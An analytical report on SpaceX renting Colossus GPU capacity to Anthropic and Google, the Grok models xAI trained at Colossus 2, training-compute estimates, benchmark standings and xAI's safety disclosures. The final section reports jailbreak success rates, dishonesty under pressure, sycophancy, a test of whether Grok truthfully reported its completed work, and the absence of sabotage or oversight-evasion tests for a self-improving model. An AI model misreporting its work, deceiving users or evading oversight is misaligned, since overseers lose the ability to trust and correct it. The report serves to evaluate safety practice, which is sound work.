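A GPU loses value every month whether or not anyone uses it. If a developer has more GPUs than it can use well for its own models, renting some out makes sense, even to a rival, particularly if the rival could eventually get computing power elsewhere. The drawback is that the rival can improve its products sooner.

The simplest explanation for the May deal is that SpaceX had spare capacity. Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because training had already moved to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. The two accounts are compatible, since SpaceX would have more reason to lease out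 a site that was awkward to use for training.

Spare capacity explains the later rentals less well. By August Musk was telling engineers that anyone who wasted GPUs could lose their job, and he made some of them justify their GPU use every week, according to the New York Times report that 凤凰网 summarizes. A company with idle GPUs would have less reason to do that. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk has also sidelined Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator.

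SpaceX also needed cash in the spring, when it had a large bridge loan to replace, and Anthropic's contract made the upcoming share sale easier. But SpaceX kept adding tenants after that sale, so the need for cash explains the timing of the first deal better than it explains the later ones.

The evidence that renting has become a business of its own is now stronger than before. In its registration statement, SpaceX already expected more contracts of this kind, though with "a limited number" of customers. It described the arrangement as flexible because it could take the GPUs back for its own models if needed. Since then it has moved further toward renting, and in November it announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centers in Arizona and Texas. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Musk was reluctant at first but now tells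 staff that what matters most is how much money each chip earns.

Grok does badly by that standard. Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter, if it is the "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts, as Bloomberg has reported. That leaves $2.53 billion of the AI segment's revenue for Grok, X, Cursor and every other tenant. Even if xAI's roughly 345,000 GPUs had earned all of it, they would have made only about $3.35 per GPU-hour, compared with the $5.27 Anthropic paid. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Grok because GPUs that are training a new model earn nothing until the model is finished. Musk still seems to have concluded that renting out compute pays better. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reports that in August he briefly renamed the chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete".

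Some reports exaggerate how far the change has gone. Udinmwen writes that SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting to Anthropic and Google, but Gerut reported that the whole AI segment brought in just over half of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's share was 34.5 percent, and Google's payments had not started. Udinmwen's claim could become true in early 2027, when the three known tenants should be paying about $12.5 billion a quarter.

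SpaceX has a bolder long-term forecast of $300 billion to $500 billion in revenue from AI infrastructure once it has 10 GW running, according to 凤凰网. If that is an annual figure, it matches current rents. 10 GW would power about 5 million GPUs, which would rent for $240 billion to $515 billion a year at the prices Anthropic and Google agreed to. SpaceX therefore seems to assume that prices will stay about this high even after it and its competitors have built several times as much capacity.

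### Why Anthropic depends on a competitor

Anthropic needed more computing capacity quickly. Its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year by May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it had been rationing access to Claude. On the day it announced the SpaceX deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, on most paid plans. Its other large deals would take longer to supply capacity. Amazon was to provide nearly 1 GW of new capacity by the end of 2026, and 5 GW from Google and Broadcom would only begin to arrive in 2027.

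Anthropic could afford the high price. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing. At that ratio, a GPU-hour costing $5.27 would support almost $11 of revenue. The ratio is only an average and includes computing for training, but it shows why Anthropic would rather pay a rival than turn customers away.

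Anthropic faces the risk that SpaceX could take the GPUs back. Anthropic warned investors that suppliers who are also competitors might put their own needs ahead of Anthropic's, or learn about its plans from the capacity it orders. It wrote this about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but SpaceX has the same incentives and a much shorter contract. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the SpaceX capacity as a stopgap that either side can end before its replacement is ready.

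Anthropic has some protection because its software can move work between Nvidia, Amazon, Google and AMD chips, and it has begun leasing data centers of its own through a program called Anthropic Direct. But it would still need to find spare capacity elsewhere, and replacing $3.1 billion worth of computing a month at 90 days' notice would be very hard.

SpaceX would also have trouble replacing Anthropic, because few companies could take over a contract this large. In June it told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's GPUs, or use them itself. That was believable for 325,000 GPUs during a shortage, but the monthly payment is now two and a half times as large. Unless Grok's own use grows enormously, SpaceX has little reason to end its biggest customer's contract in 2027. Anthropic has more reason to leave, because the long-term capacity it has ordered from others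 will start to arrive that year.

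## The Grok models trained on Colossus 2

In its registration statement, SpaceX names only Grok 5 as a Grok model in training at Colossus 2. xAI had not released Grok 5 by early December 2026. It released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between July and September instead, and the chips it used suggest that it trained them at Colossus 2 as well.

### Which models came from Colossus 2

Grok version numbers are a poor guide to which releases are built on a new base model. Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces the base model. A company can then make several releases from the same base by training it further on selected data and with reinforcement learning.

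xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, followed by Grok 4.20. The latest release when SpaceX filed was Grok 4.3. *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026), a notice from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, dates that release to April 30, 2026. xAI may have done some of the training for these models on Colossus 2's first cluster, which was running from October 2025, but nothing public shows that it did.

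The evidence for Grok 4.5 is better. Musk posted on June 28 that it used a new base model, V9, with 1.5 trillion parameters. That was about three times the size of "v8-small", the model then running Grok on X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) later confirmed the size, placing Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale model family".

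The company said it trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of GB300s, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Colossus 2 is the only one of the two Memphis sites known to have GB300s. Epoch AI first saw a block of 110,000 there on April 6, and by late May Musk was saying V9 had finished training. Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* describes a model of the same size, pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs. That model is almost certainly V9, and the GPU count is consistent with the block at Colossus 2. xAI could have rented GB300s elsewhere, but it had little reason to while it was renting out its own.

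Grok 4.6 has the same base model. Grok 4.7 has a new, larger one, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), but xAI did not give its size.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Who gave the size | Where xAI trained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | Unknown | | Unknown, probably Colossus 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | By April 7, 2026 | Unknown | | Unknown |
| Grok 4.3 | April 30, 2026 | Unknown | | Unknown |
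| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | 1.5 trillion | Musk, then xAI | Probably Colossus 2 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | 1.5 trillion | xAI | Probably Colossus 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | More than Grok 4.6 | xAI | Probably Colossus 2 |
| Grok 4.8 | Limited testing | 2.5 trillion | Musk | Probably Colossus 2 |
| Grok 5 | Not released | 6 trillion, perhaps 10 trillion | Musk | Colossus 2, according to SpaceX |

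In June Musk also promised a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. xAI released one model a month from July to September, although Grok 4.6 reused an existing base. The company released no models in October or November.

### What became of Grok 5

At an investment conference on November 14, 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and would work with text, images, video and audio. He gave it about a 10 percent chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, reports that he planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

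The comparison with Grok 4 is doubtful. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* puts Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion parameters, while Musk's statement implies 3 trillion.

xAI said in January that Grok 5 was in training. On April 8 Musk posted that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, without saying which would become Grok 5. On August 4 he told investors that he planned to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years. Either xAI intended to add this in a later stage, or it had restarted at least part of the training since January.

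On November 10 Musk said that Grok 5 should beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but might need another two or three months. That would put its release between mid-January and mid-February 2027, about ten months after the original deadline.

Part of the delay seems to come from new software. Musk said xAI had replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used tools for building and running models, with its own programs in C and C++. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), he gives this as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer. 新智元 reports that the work took six to eight months and that engineers from SpaceX's Starlink and Starship programs helped.

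Grok 4.8 is therefore the newest Grok available outside the company, but only to selected users. Musk said in mid-November that a limited rollout would be followed by a week or two of improvements, and that time has passed. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, traces a rumored December 9 release date to a pale "9" in a teaser image, which is weak evidence.

### From chips to training operations

Developers measure the size of a training run by counting the additions and multiplications it takes:

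Training operations = number of GPUs × operations per second per GPU × utilization × seconds

Take the 220,000 GPUs that Colossus 2 had in April 2026. A Blackwell GPU can do about 2.5 quadrillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. If the cluster runs at 35 percent of its maximum speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

220,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷

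Utilization is the least certain of these factors. It depends on the memory, network and software, and on how often GPUs fail. The number format also matters because the same chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but these are less precise and engineers cannot use them for every step.

All the factors multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the total.

| Change to the example | Training operations |
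|---|---|
| No change | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 110,000 GPUs | 0.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 550,000 GPUs | 4.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 25 percent utilization | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit numbers throughout | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| A seventh of the GPUs | 0.24 × 10²⁷ |

The last row shows what each of the seven models that Musk mentioned in April would get from an equal share.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the basic example is more than three times as large. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 took over ten times as much computing as its predecessor. xAI trained both models at Colossus 1 within a few months of each other, so the reported increase probably applies only to reinforcement learning.

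xAI has not published a total for Grok 4.5. If it pretrained V9 on one block of 110,000 GB300s from April 6 until late May, about 50 days, the formula gives roughly 4 × 10²⁶. The run could have started before the satellite image or used fewer GPUs. Still, on this estimate Grok 4.5 took no more computing than Grok 4, which came out a year earlier.

The total can also be estimated from the model itself:

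Pretraining operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × units of text

Grok 4.5 is a "mixture of experts", according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. In such a model, each unit of text, usually a word or part of one, passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters, so a model with trillions of parameters may use a small fraction at a time. For each unit of text, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction.

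Suppose xAI trains a 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 on 50 trillion tokens. Pretraining would take 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, or 108 days on the example cluster, if all the parameters are active, and 11 days if only a tenth are. Reinforcement learning and failed attempts would add to this. But Colossus 2 has had at least 220,000 GPUs since April, so a lack of hardware is unlikely to be the main reason Grok 5 is late.

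The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The cluster in the example would pass that threshold in 14.4 hours, and a seventh of it would take a little over four days.

Grok 4.5 was not available in the EU at launch (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The threshold alone can't explain that, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was already about 50 times over it.

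### How Grok compares with the leading models

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. In 2026, Grok came closest to the top of the index in August, when Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026).

A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported a score of 54 for Grok 4.5, compared with 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

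xAI has since fallen back. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index on October 27, Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Grok 4.7 had been out for five weeks, so unless the company had not yet tested it, it scored no more than 50.

The leaders moved further ahead in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with 62 points, five more than its predecessor.

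| Date | Best released Grok | Grok's score | Top score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| August 12 | Grok 4.6 | 61 | 63 | 2 |
| October 27 | Grok 4.7 | 50 or less | 58 | 8 or more |
| November 17 | Grok 4.7 | 50 or less | 62 or more | About 12 or more |

Changes to the index account for some of the growth in the gap. The October version dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which Grok 4.6 had come second, and gave a quarter of the weight to science. Scores before and after the change are not directly comparable, but Grok's fall from third or fourth place to sixth or lower is too large for the new tests to explain fully.

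xAI's own results for Grok 4.7 are also mixed. It published a table of seven benchmarks comparing the model with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 51.8% | 41.7% |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 71.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| EEBench (electronics) | 64.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% |
| AA Briefcase (office work) | 1,657 | 1,678 | 1,487 |
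| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long computer tasks) | 38.0% | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| Harvey (legal work) | 19.6% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 56.7% | 62.1% | 60.5% |

Grok 4.7 leads on two of the seven, electronics and law. OpenAI already had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, but xAI included it only in charts separate from this table. On GDPval, Grok 4.7 beat GPT-6 Astra 1,695 to 1,542.

Company benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability by accident. In July xAI reported that Grok 4.5 had beaten every rival on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, with 29 percent against 26 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 (SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026)). On a revised version of the test a month later, Grok 4.5 still scored 29 percent, but Opus 4.8 scored 49 percent and Grok 4.5 came last of eight models. Cursor also admitted that part of its own code had ended up in Grok 4.5's training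 data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

Price has been one of xAI's strengths. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. In August, no rival model had both a higher score and a lower cost per task than Grok 4.6. By November, this was true only of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Musk's forecasts for these models have been too optimistic. In August he said Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). It arrived almost two weeks late and did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in August, on two of xAI's own seven benchmarks.

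In September, Musk forecast that xAI would match Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within two to three months, or by December at the latest. Asked on November 10 whether Grok 4.8 could beat Opus 5.5, he replied "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Unless Grok 4.8 is far better than Musk expects, his September forecast will be wrong.

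### Does more computing make a better model?

Researchers have found that a language model's prediction errors fall fairly steadily as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. These "scaling laws" are the main argument for building a site like Colossus 2. But each further improvement of the same size takes several times more computing, and a rival could still train a better model on the same chips.

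Grok 4.7 scored 38.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 20.3 percent for Grok 4.6. The gain fits the argument for scale, since xAI used a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run. But xAI also gave the model harder practice tasks, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the extra computing.

Grok 4.6 is better evidence that data and methods matter. It scored five points higher than Grok 4.5 on the Intelligence Index without using a larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the improvement to a longer supplemental training run and to better data and training procedures. The longer run used more compute, but little compared with training a new base model from scratch.

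Grok 4.5 had scored 18 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the same scale, the largest jump of the year. If Grok 4.3 was the 0.5-trillion-parameter model xAI was using on X, the base model had tripled in size. But Grok 4.5 was also the first Grok trained jointly with Cursor, on trillions of units of data showing how programmers and AI agents work. Both changes probably helped, especially in coding.

Competitors have also done well with smaller models. 新智元 reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu runs some layers of its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 model repeatedly, and that the model is said to perform like others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

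Software is the best-documented reason for xAI's delays, though the account comes from Musk, who has an interest in presenting the lost time as useful. The software rewrite could speed up later training. If it raised utilization from 35 to 45 percent, 220,000 GPUs would do as much work as about 283,000 did before.

Staff departures may also have slowed Grok's development. At least half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, and senior researchers who leave take with them what they learned from failed experiments. There is no public evidence of how much this slowed any particular model. Cursor's engineers have made up for some of the loss.

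**Rented-out capacity** explains less than it seems to, because xAI probably still has about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 for itself and Cursor, though tenants may use more than half of the cluster. In 100 days at 35 percent utilization, those GPUs could do about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, five times the estimate for Grok 4. xAI has to divide them among several models, experiments and users, so its researchers may still be short of GPUs, but it has enough for one very large run if it prioritizes that run.

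Colossus 2 seems to have let xAI train new models quickly and in parallel, but its size has not put Grok ahead. Grok 5 will be a better test of scale if xAI discloses enough to interpret the result. 新智元 points out that one model can neither prove nor refute the scaling laws, and that xAI has not published Grok 5's active parameter count or training compute.

### What xAI published about safety

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted. It published one on August 20.

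xAI's record on model cards has improved since then. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated the day of the model's release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) explains how the company trained the model to reason about its refusal policy before answering. Grok 4.5 again launched without a card, according to handyai's *Model Drop*, but one followed six days later. The card for Grok 4.6 came out on release day, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* lists an official card for Grok 4.7 too.

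xAI measures its models against a risk policy called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It published the policy to comply with a California law on advanced AI, and it covers both deliberate misuse and loss of control over a model, according to Longterm Wiki's *xAI*. The Grok 4.6 card is the fullest account of how xAI applies it. Some results improved on Grok 4.5 and others got worse.

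| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attempts to bypass the safeguards that succeeded | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Successful attempts on another such test, StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100% |
| Risky cybersecurity requests answered | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Failures on self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
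| Answers with made-up claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |

Most of the failure rates are low, but a small percentage can still mean many failures for a model with millions of users. xAI also designed many of the tests itself. In the cybersecurity test, for example, xAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 35.7 percent of the risky requests, five times as many as Grok 4.6. The size of that gap depends heavily on which requests xAI considers risky.

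xAI also explains too little about the biology results in the card. Without its safeguards, Grok 4.6 answered 67.4 percent of questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent in the original study. xAI concludes that the model is below its safety thresholds and would give a trained person only limited help, but it does not print the thresholds next to the scores.

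Outside organizations did some of the safety testing. Scale AI ran a test of requests about radiological and nuclear weapons, and xAI gave unnamed evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to test its hacking ability. The biotechnology company LatchBio tested biological safety. In a post about those results, SpaceXAI wrote that it considers refusing legitimate biology work and helping with misuse "equally serious". Needless refusals delay useful research, but the worst misuse could start an epidemic, so treating the two errors as equal is hard to defend for the most dangerous requests.

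xAI claims that Grok 4.7 has an entirely new set of safeguards. On the latest version of its cybersecurity test, the model let through 3.3 percent of risky requests. It also had the highest score on LatchBio's benchmark, 62.4 percent.

Loss of control gets much less attention. The Grok 4.6 card describes an experiment in which an early version of the model worked for five hours on making its own software faster. It tried 297 changes and proposed seven, and xAI now uses three of them. Yet the card includes no test of whether the model would sabotage such work or try to avoid human oversight. The closest tests measure honesty under pressure and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

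xAI also dropped a relevant test. In the Grok 4.5 card, it checked whether the model truthfully reported the work it had done, such as edits and bug fixes. Its reports were fully true 84 percent of the time, against 59 percent for Opus 4.8. The Grok 4.6 card leaves this test out, although xAI promotes that model for longer tasks, where users are less able to check every step.

xAI was careless with other parts of the cards. The Grok 4.5 card reports scores of 38.4 percent for Grok and 40.7 percent for Opus 4.8 on both a web research test and an unrelated test of database predictions. A month later xAI put both models at about 85 percent on the web research test, so it had probably copied the earlier web research scores by mistake. It also corrected four sets of results in the Grok 4.6 card five days after publication, and listed the corrections openly.

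Neither card says how much compute was used in training, how many GPUs were used or in which data center. xAI does disclose that both models were trained on anonymized records of how people use Cursor. That is more than it disclosed before, when Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing which data from its own products it used in training.
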